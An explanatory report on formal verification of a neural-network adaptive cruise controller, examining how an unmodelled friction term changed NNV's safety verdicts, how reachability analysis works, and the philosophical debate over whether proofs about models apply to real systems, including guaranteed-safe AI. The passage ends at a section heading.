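# Sim-to-real mismatch in learned controllers: adaptive cruise control and the unmodelled friction term

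## The controller, the car and the simulated car

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that operates a machine and gets its behaviour from training rather than from formulas written by an engineer. The training mostly happens in simulation, where a car can leave the road repeatedly without causing harm. No simulation matches the machine exactly, so a controller that follows a safety rule with the simulated car may break it with a real car, or even with a slightly different simulated one.

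Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a distance behind the car in front. In *NNV*, a paper on a software tool that proves statements about neural networks, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied a network that does this job. They found it safe for some starting speeds on a friction-free model of the car, but unsafe for all of them once they added a small friction term. The word "unsafe" means less here than it sounds.

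### Cruise control as a closed loop

Ordinary cruise control holds a car at the speed the driver sets. It measures the car's speed, compares it with the set speed and adjusts the throttle. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, name the changing slope of the road as the main disturbance. When the car slows on a hill, the controller measures the drop in speed and increases the throttle.

In engineering terms, the controller chooses the throttle setting, and the plant is the physical system it controls, here the car. They form a closed loop because the throttle command changes the car's speed, and the speed changes the next command. Open-loop control would instead calculate the throttle angle for 30 m/s in advance and leave it there. According to a University of Illinois control course, this works badly because passengers change the car's mass, hills and wind vary, and equations for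 engines and tyres are imprecise.

Feedback corrects for all of that without anyone having to identify the cause, so a small error in the description of a car is often harmless. But a controller's safety also depends on the car, because the network issues the same command for the same inputs whether or not that command suits the car. An engineer therefore can't assess safety before a drive without a plant model, the set of equations that represents the plant in a simulation or a proof.

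Adaptive cruise control adds a radar, which measures the distance between the car under control (the ego car) and the car it follows (the lead car), and the difference between their speeds. The controller holds the set speed when there is room ahead (speed mode) and holds a distance from the lead car when there is not (spacing mode). In *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, a worked example from MathWorks, the company that makes Matlab, the controller uses speed mode if the actual gap is at least the safe gap and spacing mode otherwise. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the two aims compete, and that production cars handle them with classical control laws, not neural networks.

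### The network

The network that takes the controller's place in the 2020 experiment is tiny by current standards. It is a feed-forward network: numbers enter at one end, pass through a row of layers and leave at the other, with no loops and no memory of earlier inputs. Each layer holds 20 neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up together with a learned constant, and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

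y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The max(0, ·) step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, published four cruise controllers of this kind as test problems for verification tools, with three, five, seven and ten hidden layers. The 2020 experiment uses the five-layer size. The final step combines the last 20 values into one number without a ReLU, so the command can be negative, which braking requires. The network has 1,821 learned numbers in all. Because a ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, the whole network is piecewise linear. Within each region of the input space, the command is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the weights differ between regions.

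The controller takes five inputs and outputs the acceleration the ego car should aim for. The set speed (30 m/s) and the time gap (1.4 s) are settings that stay fixed throughout a run. The ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed (lead minus ego) are measurements. JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, a page of code for another verification tool, shows how to calculate the distance and relative speed by subtracting values in the simulated cars' state.

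The network's inputs don't include either car's acceleration, so when the lead car starts to brake, the only sign of it is that the relative speed begins to fall. The inputs also don't show how much of the last command has taken effect so far.

The network issues a command every 0.1 s, and the car holds it constant until the next one (sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold). The car moves continuously and, at 30 m/s, travels 3 m between commands. The experiment covers the five seconds after the lead car brakes, which is 50 commands.

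### Two ways to train it

One way to find the weights is to copy a controller that already works, in this case a model predictive controller (MPC), which contains a plant model. At every time step, the MPC uses the model to search for the best series of commands over the next stretch of time. It sends the first command to the car, discards the rest and repeats the search with new measurements. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) argue in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* that a copy is more practical because this search needs a fairly powerful on-board computer, whereas a trained network needs very little computing time.

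To make the copy, the trainer collects many pairs of situation and command and adjusts the network's weights until its commands come close to the original's. Demarchi and colleagues copied an existing cruise-control function this way, treating it as a black box. For each of 16 combinations of time gap and extra spacing, they drew a million random situations, with ego speeds up to 50 m/s and distances up to 150 m, and minimised the mean squared difference between the network's acceleration and the original's. They used no simulated car. If the original is an MPC, however, the copy still depends on a plant model, because the MPC uses that model to predict which commands will work best.

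In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) write that they trained cruise-control networks of the same four sizes to replace an existing MPC. The 2020 paper mentions only that its five-layer network was trained with the friction-free model, but that network was probably also trained by imitation.

Reinforcement learning, the other common method, trains the network without an existing controller to copy. The network drives the simulated car, a formula called the reward scores the outcome, and over many runs the training algorithm shifts the weights towards commands that led to higher scores. Lin and colleagues used a reward that equally penalised the error in the gap, the size of the command, and the jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. For an emergency-braking controller, Tran and colleagues in 2019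 penalised any collision according to its impact and also penalised stopping too far short of the obstacle. After 1,000 training runs in the driving simulator CARLA, the car in one trial began braking 97.3 m from the obstacle at about 92 km/h and stopped 1.88 m short of it. MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control* applies reinforcement learning to cruise control, using the same vehicle model as the company's MPC example.

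Neither training method makes the safety rule binding on the network. An MPC can treat a minimum distance as a hard limit, but a network trained to copy the MPC only approximates its commands. In reinforcement learning, the distance is one penalty among several, and Lin and colleagues noted in 2019 that the method could not guarantee hard limits. Both methods also tie the network to a particular plant model, unless the trainer deliberately varies the simulated car.

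### The simulated car

The plant model has six states, three for each car. Write x for a car's position, v for its speed, g for its acceleration (nothing to do with gravity) and a for the acceleration command, and let a prime mark the rate of change. Then each car obeys

x′ = v,  v′ = g,  g′ = −2g + 2a − μv²

with μ = 0.0001. For the ego car, a comes from the network. For the lead car it comes from the test scenario, a sudden and constant braking command.

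The first two equations define speed as the rate of change of position and acceleration as the rate of change of speed. The third describes how the car responds to commands. Its first two terms equal 2(a − g), so the acceleration moves towards the command at a rate proportional to the difference between them. This is a lag with a time constant of half a second. If the command drops to −3 m/s² while the car is cruising, the actual acceleration, ignoring the last term, is about −1.9 m/s² after half a second and −2.6 m/s² after one second. In the 0.1 s between consecutive commands, the car makes up only 18% of the difference.

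The last term, −μv², is the friction term. It grows with the square of the speed, as air drag does. The 2019 and 2020 papers call μ a friction parameter. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) calls it a coefficient for air drag, which is the better name. That report covers a yearly competition among verification tools that still uses this car. The term appears beside the command in the third equation, so it affects the speed only through the same half-second lag as the command.

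The lag is older than the friction term. Tran and colleagues credit their diagram of the system to the MathWorks example, which relates commanded acceleration to speed by the transfer function 1/(s(0.5s + 1)). The factor 1/(0.5s + 1) is the half-second lag, and 1/s integrates acceleration to give speed. MathWorks says the formula approximates the vehicle's throttle and inertia, and it contains no drag. The example also includes the set speed of 30 m/s, the 1.4 s time gap, the 0.1 s control period and the 10 m standstill spacing, but not the friction term, which appears with the 2019 benchmark of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues.

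Setting μ to zero gives the MathWorks car, which Tran and colleagues used as their friction-free model. Without the squared term the equations are linear, and they converted them into discrete steps of 0.1 s. The conversion is exact at the moments when the network runs, because the commands are constant within each step. They left the version with friction in continuous time.

Both versions of the benchmark car respond to commands differently from a real Prius. Lin and colleagues fitted the same kind of lag to a detailed simulation of a 2015 Toyota Prius and got 0.12, 0.09 and 0.13 s on three standard driving cycles. They also cite road tests in which a lag of 0.1 s fitted a Prius well, with a further delay of 0.2 s before the car began to respond to a command. The benchmark car has a lag five times as long and no delay. Missing air drag is therefore only one way the friction-free model differs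 from a real car, and there is little reason to assume it is the main one.

### The safe-distance rule

The safety requirement in all of this is a single inequality. At every moment the gap to the lead car must be at least

10 m + 1.4 s × (speed of the ego car)

The required gap is 10 + 42 = 52 m at 30 m/s, 38 m at 20 m/s, and 10 m for a stationary car. The safety margin is the actual gap minus the required gap, and the car violates the rule when this drops below zero.

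Braking helps the margin because it slows the approach to the lead car and lowers the requirement by 1.4 m for every 1 m/s of speed lost. The margin changes at the rate v_lead − v_ego − 1.4g, where g is the ego car's acceleration. An ego car that slows at 3 m/s² gains 4.2 m of margin per second from the falling requirement alone, so its margin shrinks only while it is closing on the lead car at more than 4.2 m/s. The half-second lag delays this gain, so timing matters a good deal.

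MathWorks uses this same distance as the boundary between its two modes. If a controller responded to spacing only at that boundary, it would already be about to break the rule. An MPC avoids this by predicting future spacing, and a network trained to imitate it has to reproduce the early reaction from the current measurements alone.

Breaking the rule means following too closely, not necessarily crashing. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m apart, have a margin of −12 m but will not collide while their speeds stay equal. The literature blurs this distinction. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues introduce the test as a check for "a collision" within five seconds but then write down the safe-distance rule, and Sasaki and colleagues keep the same wording in 2026. In these papers, "unsafe" means that the gap was too short at some moment, perhaps by centimetres.

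The rule does not exclude crashes either. It does not include the lead car's speed, so an ego car travelling at 30 m/s satisfies it with a stationary car 52 m ahead. The ego car would need 150 m to stop at a steady 3 m/s², the hardest braking the MathWorks example allows. VeriVITAL's *Control Systems*, a tutorial for the NNV tool, simplifies the check further, testing only whether the gap stays above 10 m. A gap of 20 m at 30 m/s passes that test but is 32 m shorter than the full rule requires.

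### Model mismatch and the sim-to-real gap

Model mismatch is any difference between a plant model and the plant, or between two plant models. The sim-to-real gap is the change in a controller's behaviour between its training simulator and the real system. An engineer can measure mismatch without a controller, but the gap exists only for a particular controller. A large mismatch may cause hardly any gap if feedback compensates for it, while a small mismatch may make a controller break a rule it was already close to breaking.

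In the 2020 experiment, Tran and colleagues compared two plant models, with no real car. They drew a warning about real systems from the result, reasoning that simulated and real plants always differ. Their 2019 emergency-braking study used a longer chain of models. They trained the network in CARLA, fitted a two-state linear model to CARLA's car, and proved safety for the linear model. The "actual" system in that paper is the one in CARLA. Mismatch can enter at each link in such a chain, and a proof covers only the last model. Fulton and Platzer write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that verification gives confidence in a system "only if reality matches the verified model".

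What counts as mismatch depends on what the model already allows for. Lin and colleagues' "modeling errors" include neglected delays, disturbances and the difference between a simple and a detailed vehicle model. Their equations assume that the lead car drives at constant speed, so braking by the lead car is also a modelling error. In the cruise-control benchmark, that braking is not a mismatch because it is part of the scenario.

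Adversarial inputs are a different problem from model mismatch, although papers on neural network safety often open with them. An opponent makes a small change to the network's input, chosen to do harm. Sasaki and colleagues recall the classic case, in which a barely perceptible change to an image makes a trained network misclassify it. The equivalent on the road would be someone tampering with the radar signal, so that the network receives false readings while the car still behaves as the model predicts. Under model mismatch, nobody is interfering and the readings are correct, but the car responds to the command differently from the simulated car.

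Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in a network's training data and those that arise in use. A lead car that brakes harder than any in training causes a shift even if the plant model is perfect, so Lin and colleagues test inputs outside the training range separately from modelling errors. Mismatch can cause a distribution shift, because a car that responds differently may reach speeds and distances that never occurred in training. But even at familiar speeds and distances, mismatch can make the car follow too closely, because a command that slowed the car enough in training now slows it slightly less.

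## What a verifier computes and what its verdict is about

A simulation of the cruise-control benchmark starts from one exact state, such as an ego car at 30.2 m/s with the lead car 60.7 m ahead, and follows it for five seconds. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so no number of simulations can cover every possible start. Reachability analysis, the method behind the 2020 verdicts, follows a set of states at once. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the closed loop can reach at that time from any allowed starting state. If none of these sets contains a state that breaks the safe-distance rule, no trajectory of the model breaks it.

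### Following a set around the loop

In 2019 Tran and colleagues laid out the procedure for a plant model that advances in discrete steps. It begins with the set X of starting states, and each pass covers 0.1 s:

1. Turn the states into network inputs with a matrix multiplication, Y = CX.
2. Push Y through the network one layer at a time. The result is the set U of all commands the network can issue from those states.
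3. Move the cars: the next set is AX + BU, where the matrices A and B hold the car equations, converted to steps of 0.1 s.
4. Compare the new set with the safe-distance rule, then go back to step 1.

Fifty passes cover the five seconds.

The addition in step 3 can overestimate the range of possible speeds if the program stores only ranges. In a toy example, the ego car's speed is 30 + α m/s, with α anywhere between −1 and 1, and the controller reduces it by 1 + α m/s over the next second. Faster cars brake harder, so every car ends up at exactly 29 m/s. A program that stores only ranges adds a speed between 29 and 31 to a change between −2 and 0, and gets a range of 27 to 31 m/s. The upper bound comes from pairing the fastest car with the slowest car's command, which the controller would never do. The range doubles in width when it should shrink to a point, and the next pass starts from the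 doubled range.

Tran and colleagues analysed their emergency-braking network with ranges and with an older method based on polyhedra. After two steps, both methods produced sets too large to be useful, because neither kept the connection between the state and the command.

### Star sets

A star set keeps that connection. It consists of a centre c, some basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and a list of linear inequalities that the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ must satisfy. The set contains every point

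c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. In the benchmark, the starting positions and speeds of the two cars vary within small ranges and both accelerations start at zero. That is a star in six dimensions with four basis vectors and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 1 on each coefficient. An ego speed between 30 and 30.5 m/s, for instance, becomes 30.25 + 0.25α.

The program needs only two operations to pass such a set through a ReLU network, and both take little compute. It applies a weighted sum plus a constant by transforming only the centre and the basis vectors, and it cuts the set along a flat boundary by adding only one inequality. The output set of commands uses the same coefficients as the input set of states, so the program can combine the two coefficient by coefficient. In the toy example, it gets (30 + α) − (1 + α) = 29.

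Checking a star against the safety rule is also easy. The safety margin is a weighted sum of states minus 10 m, so finding its smallest value over the star is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

### How a ReLU splits a set

Suppose two neurons in a layer have formed their weighted sums but have not yet applied the ReLU. Over the current set, the sums are

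z₁ = 1 + 2α₁,  z₂ = 3 + α₁ + α₂

with both coefficients between −1 and 1. The centre is (1, 3) and the basis vectors are (2, 1) and (0, 1). The second sum lies between 1 and 5, so its ReLU passes it on unchanged. The first lies between −1 and 3 and changes sign at α₁ = −0.5, so the program cuts the set there.

Where α₁ ≥ −0.5, the ReLU changes nothing, so this piece keeps its centre and basis vectors and gains one inequality. Where α₁ < −0.5, the ReLU sets z₁ to zero. The centre becomes (0, 3), both basis vectors become (0, 1), and the piece collapses into a line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3.5). Together, the two resulting stars describe the output exactly.

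### Many small sets or one large one

Every neuron whose sum changes sign over a piece cuts that piece again. The cruise controller has 100 ReLUs, so a single pass could in principle produce 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, but it produces far fewer. Over a small set, most neurons' sums stay on one side of zero, and the program finds those neurons first and skips them. All the pieces then go into the next pass, where they can split again.

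On the emergency-braking system, Tran and colleagues' exact analysis slowed down much more than their approximate method as the number of steps grew. For five steps, the exact analysis took about 12 seconds of computing and the approximate one took 10. For 50 steps, the exact analysis took 831 seconds and the approximate one took 104.

The approximate method draws a box around all the pieces after each step and uses only the box in the next step. For the two pieces above, the box has z₁ between 0 and 3 and z₂ between 1 and 5. It contains the point (0, 5), which no input produces, since z₂ stays below 3.5 wherever the cut sets the first neuron's output to zero. The box is an over-approximation, meaning a computed set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. The method is still sound, meaning that it never classifies an unsafe model as safe, because the box includes every reachable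 state.

The boxes can be larger than necessary, and any excess in one step carries into the next. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a rival verification method, describes this compounding looseness under its usual name, the wrapping effect. The size of the effect depends on the system. In the emergency-braking analysis, the boxes were almost exact for 45 steps and only slightly too large in the last five.

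### Why the friction term needs other tools

All of this relies on the plant being linear. The friction term squares the speed, so a speed of 30 + α gives 900 + 60α + α². The α² term makes the set curved, and a star with finitely many flat sides can't represent a curved set exactly.

A verifier can still enclose the v² term between two straight lines. For speeds between 29 and 31 m/s, v² lies between 60v − 900 and 60v − 899. After multiplication by μ = 0.0001, the lines are only 0.0001 m/s³ apart, so the enclosure adds very little slack. Sidrane and colleagues use piecewise-linear bounds of this kind to enclose nonlinear functions in discrete-time models.

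An engineer who replaces the nonlinear equations with a linear model needs the model to enclose the original system, meaning that it can reach every state the original can reach. A proof about the model then carries over to the original. If the model is merely close to the nonlinear equations, the original system may reach states that the model never reaches, and a proof about the model establishes nothing about the original.

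For NNV's version with friction, which runs in continuous time, Tran and colleagues used a separate program, CORA, to handle the car's equations. CORA divides each 0.1 s control period into smaller steps, replaces the equations with linear ones and adds a bound on the error. It stores the result as a zonotope, which is a star whose coefficients each range independently between −1 and 1. The last zonotope in each period goes back to the network.

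Newer tools can approximate a curved set more closely. A polynomial zonotope allows products of coefficients, so it can represent the α² term. A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval guaranteed to contain the remaining error. Of the four tools that Sasaki and colleagues report on in 2026, CORA now uses polynomial zonotopes, and CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant.

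NNV can analyze only the linear, discrete-time plant exactly. When the plant includes friction, NNV can only over-approximate, which limits how it can reach a verdict.

### SAFE, UNSAFE and UNKNOWN

SAFE means that the computed sets never touched the unsafe region. They contain every reachable state, so this is a proof, for the model.

A verdict of UNSAFE requires a counterexample, which is a starting state whose trajectory breaks the rule. An exact analysis lets the program compute every counterexample. If the analysis is approximate, an overlap with the unsafe region may come only from the approximation, so the program has to search for a counterexample separately. In the 2020 experiment, Tran and colleagues had NNV simulate 1,000 random starting states from the set being checked and report UNSAFE if any of them broke the rule.

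One bad start is therefore enough for an UNSAFE verdict on a range of starting speeds, even if nearly all starts in that range are fine.

Simulation programs round numbers and approximate the motion between steps, so a simulated violation is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. CORA's developers confirm each violation with a second, set-based calculation because, as Sasaki and colleagues write, "simulations are not sound". This check matters only for violations small enough to be numerical error.

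UNKNOWN means that the enlarged set touched the unsafe region but the search found no counterexample. This happened in 2019 when Tran and colleagues tested four cruise-control networks on ten starting ranges each and got "uncertain" in nine of the 40 cases. The possible values of the gap overlapped with those of the required gap, but random simulations from the same starting ranges found no violation. The values can overlap even when every trajectory is safe, because the smallest gap and the largest required gap may belong to different trajectories.

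Whether UNKNOWN means "probably safe" depends on how thorough the search was. If one start in 100 breaks the rule, 1,000 random tries will almost certainly find a violation, but if only one in 1,000 does, they will find none 37% of the time.

### What the verdicts leave out

The 2020 analysis stops after five seconds. Without friction, a lead car that starts at 30 m/s and receives that experiment's braking command of −5 m/s² is still travelling at 7.5 m/s when the analysis ends, and needs another 1.5 seconds to stop. A SAFE verdict does not cover those 1.5 seconds. Running the same proof again from that point cannot extend the verdict, because a lead car at 7.5 m/s is far outside the set of starting states.

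This guarantee is time-bounded. An unbounded one needs a different kind of proof, usually based on an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every allowed starting state and no state that breaks the rule, and that the closed loop never leaves. Finding such a set is the hard part. To check that the loop never leaves it, the verifier only has to show that one step from any state in the set ends in the set, because the same argument then applies to every later step.

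The verdict also doesn't cover starting states outside the set, which is narrower than the ranges of speed and position suggest because both cars start with an acceleration of exactly zero. The set therefore excludes an ego car that is still speeding up when the lead car brakes, an ordinary situation on a road.

The analysis of the friction-free version also leaves out the moments between steps, because it checks the cars only every 0.1 s. By a rough calculation, this hardly matters. If the ego car's commanded and actual accelerations differ by at most 5 m/s², and the two cars' accelerations differ by no more than that, the margin between two checks can fall about 2 cm below the lower of the margins at those checks.

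The verdict's most important limit is that it holds for only one set of equations. Even tools that analyse the same benchmark may analyse different models. One of the four tools in the 2026 competition, immrax, cannot represent a command that stays constant for 0.1 s, so its developers treat the network as if it updated continuously. Strictly speaking, the results from immrax and CORA are therefore about different closed loops. Neither a SAFE nor an UNSAFE verdict establishes how a real car will behave. The counterexample behind an UNSAFE verdict is a trajectory of the equations, and a real car that starts from the same state may keep a safe distance.

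### Can a proof be about a car?

Some philosophers and computer scientists have concluded from this that proofs cannot reach the physical world at all. The argument is short:

1. A proof establishes something about a mathematical model.
2. The car is not the mathematical model.
3. So the proof establishes nothing about the car.

In October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof of correctness would not have exposed the problem, because the designers' model of the sky did not include the moon.

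Smith pictures a program on the left, the world on the right and a model in between. A proof of correctness concerns only the left-hand side. It shows that two formal descriptions agree, which Smith proposed calling "relative consistency". In the cruise-control case, one description is the network together with the car equations, and the other is the safe-distance rule. Smith added that a simulation also tests only the left-hand side, because the simulator is built from a model. Running the network through another million simulated braking manoeuvres would therefore add no support for the second premise.

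Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, applied similar reasoning to computers themselves. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it, but Fetzer held that no proof could guarantee the physical events a program causes when it runs on a machine. On this view, a proof about a cruise controller also does not cover the chip that runs the network.

The article caused an uproar, partly because readers thought Fetzer was calling verification worthless. Fetzer (1990) put the position more mildly in an online post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*. He wrote that proofs give "relative, inconclusive evidence" about how a program will perform and should be used alongside other methods, with more testing where lives are at stake. Charlie Martin, one of the opponents in that exchange, found almost nothing left to disagree with.

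The unqualified claim that verification is impossible is too strong. Ladkin (2019), in a post titled *Fetzer*, refuted it by pointing out that any real program provably meets a requirement that is true whatever happens. The argument is valid, but such a requirement is useless to a driver. The difficulty returns when a requirement rules out some behaviour of the car.

The better reply accepts both premises and adds a third, that every behaviour of the car is among the behaviours the model allows. Then, if no behaviour the model allows breaks the rule, the car does not break it either. Over-approximation uses the same logic, since a proof about the larger set also covers the smaller set inside it. A mathematician can prove that one set of equations allows every behaviour of another, but checking the third premise for a real car requires measurements. A later part of the report discusses what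 such measurements can support.

Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, replied to Fetzer, in essence, that theorems about a model apply to the real system to the extent that the model fits it. There is usually no way to prove the fit, but the same is true of all applied mathematics, including the mathematics of satellite orbits and bridges. He called the habit of forgetting the difference between a model and the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification".

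This seems right, but it is less reassuring in the cruise-control case. The benchmark's equations allow only one motion for each starting state and series of commands, and no real car follows that motion exactly, so the added premise is false for this model, not just uncertain. It can be true only of a model that allows a range of responses, such as any acceleration within some distance of the predicted one, and neither model in the 2020 experiment does. A SAFE verdict on either may still be a good reason to expect a real car to keep its distance, especially if the proved margin was large, but that inference needs an argument about how much small errors matter, which the proof does not include.

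Barwise also noticed that models of computers fit much better than models of their surroundings, because engineers build computers and understand them well. Many supposed program errors turn out to be situations that nobody anticipated. Paulson (2025) gives similar examples in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Researchers who tested CompCert, a largely verified compiler, found errors in its unverified parts. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, still test it, including the code their proof assumes is correct. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing.

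Paulson observes that an experienced driver can try a car briefly and predict how it will handle a steep hill, but software can fail on one peculiar input after working on all the others. A car with a learned cruise controller combines both kinds of system. The car responds smoothly, so engineers can learn a good deal about it from a limited number of measurements. The network applies different formulas to different ranges of input, so a proof over all inputs can establish things about it that road tests can't.

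### The same dispute about guaranteed-safe AI

Both sides of this argument have reappeared in a debate about much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. A guarantee consists of a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. In the cruise-control experiment, the specification is the safe-distance rule, the verifier is NNV, and the world model is the car equations.

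The proposal states that the guarantee is relative to the world model. It also includes roughly the added premise, that the world model should cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, over-approximate it.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Another critic, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply defending the proposal, points to the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had guarantees that the onboard software would run as designed, but none about the physical landing.

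The reply concedes that the guarantees are about a model but argues that a model can be right without being exact. A proof can rely on a model that only puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees, provided the temperature does stay below 50. The reply also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot went on to beat most human players. This is good evidence that a rough model can be enough for performance but, as the reply acknowledges, no evidence for a guarantee, because the springs came with no certified bound on their error. The reply suggests a runtime monitor, which checks real data during operation and switches to a backup controller when the data depart from the model.

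Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch how a guarantee could quantify doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over the 50 steps of the cruise-control analysis, ε = 0.001 gives 95% and ε = 0.01 gives 61%. The formula suits a model that is usually right and occasionally fails outright. Omitting air drag makes the model slightly wrong at every step, so ε is 1 and the guaranteed probability falls to zero, however small the drag. Handling that kind of error requires a model that allows a range of responses.

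Widening the range of behaviour a model allows makes it easier to believe that reality stays inside it, but harder to prove anything. If the lead car can stop instantly, no cruise controller can keep the safe distance. This difficulty is worse for AI systems that deal with people. Barwise thought in 1989 that modelling a computer, or even the solar system, was easy compared with modelling a user. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing a person as a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If the set is wide enough to be credible, there may be few useful properties left to prove.

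So Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but how much that matters depends on what the new problem is. For a cruise controller, it is how far a car's acceleration can depart from a formula, which engineers can measure on a test track. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the effects of a general-purpose AI system on an economy.

The proposal's most general defence is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for example, assumes that later conditions will resemble the test. But a test drive includes air drag, tyre wear and everything else that acts on the car that day, even effects nobody has thought of. A proof covers only the forces written into its equations, though it does so for every starting state in its set, including those no test driver would try.

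## The 2020 experiment with and without friction

The 2020 experiment starts with the ego car travelling at about its set speed of 30 m/s, roughly 60 m behind a lead car going at the same speed or somewhat slower. The lead driver then brakes hard. Tran and colleagues wanted to know whether the network would slow the ego car soon enough to keep the safe distance for the next five seconds.

They gave the lead car a constant command of −5 m/s² and let the starting state vary within these ranges:

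- lead car's position: 90 to 92 m
- ego car's position: 30 to 31 m
- ego car's speed: 30 to 30.5 m/s
- lead car's speed: 24 to 30 m/s, in six bands of 1 m/s

The paper's text mentions lead speeds down to 20 m/s, but its results go no lower than 24 m/s. Each of the six speed bands is a separate verification problem. Tran and colleagues ran all six on the friction-free model, which advances in 0.1 s steps, and again on the continuous-time model with μ = 0.0001.

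| Lead car's starting speed (m/s) | Without friction | Time (s) | With friction | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | SAFE | 9.60 | UNSAFE | 346.62 |
| 28–29 | SAFE | 9.45 | UNSAFE | 277.50 |
| 27–28 | SAFE | 9.82 | UNSAFE | 289.70 |
| 26–27 | UNSAFE | 17.80 | UNSAFE | 315.60 |
| 25–26 | UNSAFE | 19.24 | UNSAFE | 305.56 |
| 24–25 | UNSAFE | 18.12 | UNSAFE | 372.00 |

The runs without friction took 84 seconds in total. Those with friction took almost 32 minutes, 22.7 times as long.

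In the model without friction, the safety verdict depended on how fast the ego car was closing on the lead car at the start. The ego car started at most 1.5 m/s faster than the lead car in the highest band of lead speeds, and up to 6.5 m/s faster in the lowest. Without friction, the three bands above a lead speed of 27 m/s were safe and the three below it were unsafe. Adding friction made the upper three unsafe as well.

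After the change, NNV reported a violation even in the top band, where the ego car closes in most slowly. This is odd because a slightly different car would normally move the boundary only slightly, say from 27 to 27.2 m/s, which would make the 27–28 band unsafe but leave the two above it safe.

### What the UNSAFE verdicts rest on

Both columns come from NNV's approximate method, so each UNSAFE in the table means that the search of 1,000 random starts found a counterexample. That search may also explain why, without friction, each unsafe band took 18 or 19 seconds and each safe one took less than 10.

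Under this procedure, the violations in the friction column can't come from the looser enclosures that the nonlinear equations require NNV to use. A loose enclosure can turn SAFE into UNKNOWN, but it can't produce a trajectory that breaks the rule. If the software worked as described, each of the top three bands contains at least one start that keeps the rule without friction and breaks it with friction.

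The paper doesn't identify those starts. It also doesn't report how many of the 1,000 simulations failed, when the gap became too short, or by how much. It plots the actual and required gaps for only two bands. The plot for the top band shows no violation, so it must come from the friction-free model. The bottom band is unsafe on both models, so neither plot shows a violation that appeared only with friction.

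### How hard the network has to brake

The car equations give a rough idea of how demanding this test is. Ignoring friction, over five seconds a steady braking command of b m/s² reduces a car's speed by 4.5b m/s and the distance it travels by 10.25b m. The lead car, with b = 5, therefore travels 51.25 m less than it would have at constant speed.

When the ego car brakes, it gains 10.25b m of gap, and its lower speed reduces the required gap by 1.4 × 4.5b = 6.3b m. If its safety margin starts at m metres and it is initially c m/s faster than the lead car, its margin after five seconds is

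m − 5c − 51.25 + 16.55b

The hardest start in each band has the smallest gap, the fastest ego car and the slowest lead car, which leaves a starting margin of 6.3 m. For this start in the top band, c is 1.5 m/s and the ego car must command steady braking of at least 3.2 m/s² to keep the rule. The minimum command rises by about 0.3 m/s² with each lower band, to 3.8 m/s² in the 27–28 band and 4.7 m/s² in the bottom band.

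A controller that varies its command but never brakes harder than b can't finish with a larger margin than one that commands b throughout. So if the SAFE verdict for the 27–28 band is right, the network must command at least 3.8 m/s² of braking at some moment.

That is more than the 3 m/s² that the MathWorks example allows. Under that limit, every band in the table would contain a start that breaks the rule, with or without friction. The network evidently brakes harder than the limit allows. It may have learned from a controller with a looser limit, or it may exceed the commands it was trained to copy. The paper doesn't give a braking limit, so it's hard to tell which.

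### The authors' explanation

Tran and colleagues call the friction results "surprising" and attribute them to the network's training. They say the network works well on the linear model they trained it with, but a small friction term makes it much less safe. Their warning about real systems follows from this explanation.

The warning is modest, and most engineers would have accepted it without the experiment. The experiment also suggests that a very small mismatch can be enough to reduce safety, but the evidence for this is weaker than the wording implies. Tran and colleagues write that the controller's safety is "significantly reduced", yet a table of SAFE and UNSAFE verdicts can't establish the size of a reduction. The network also failed in half the bands on the model it was trained with, and mismatch can't explain those failures.

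The paper doesn't compare the first network with a second one trained with friction and tested on the same six bands. If the second network had passed the top three, that would have been decent evidence that the first failed because of its training model. If it had failed them too, the scenario might be too hard for a network of this kind. The paper's explanation also assumes that a term as small as μv² can use up the margin in five seconds, but the paper includes no calculation to check this.

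### The same equations in a yearly competition

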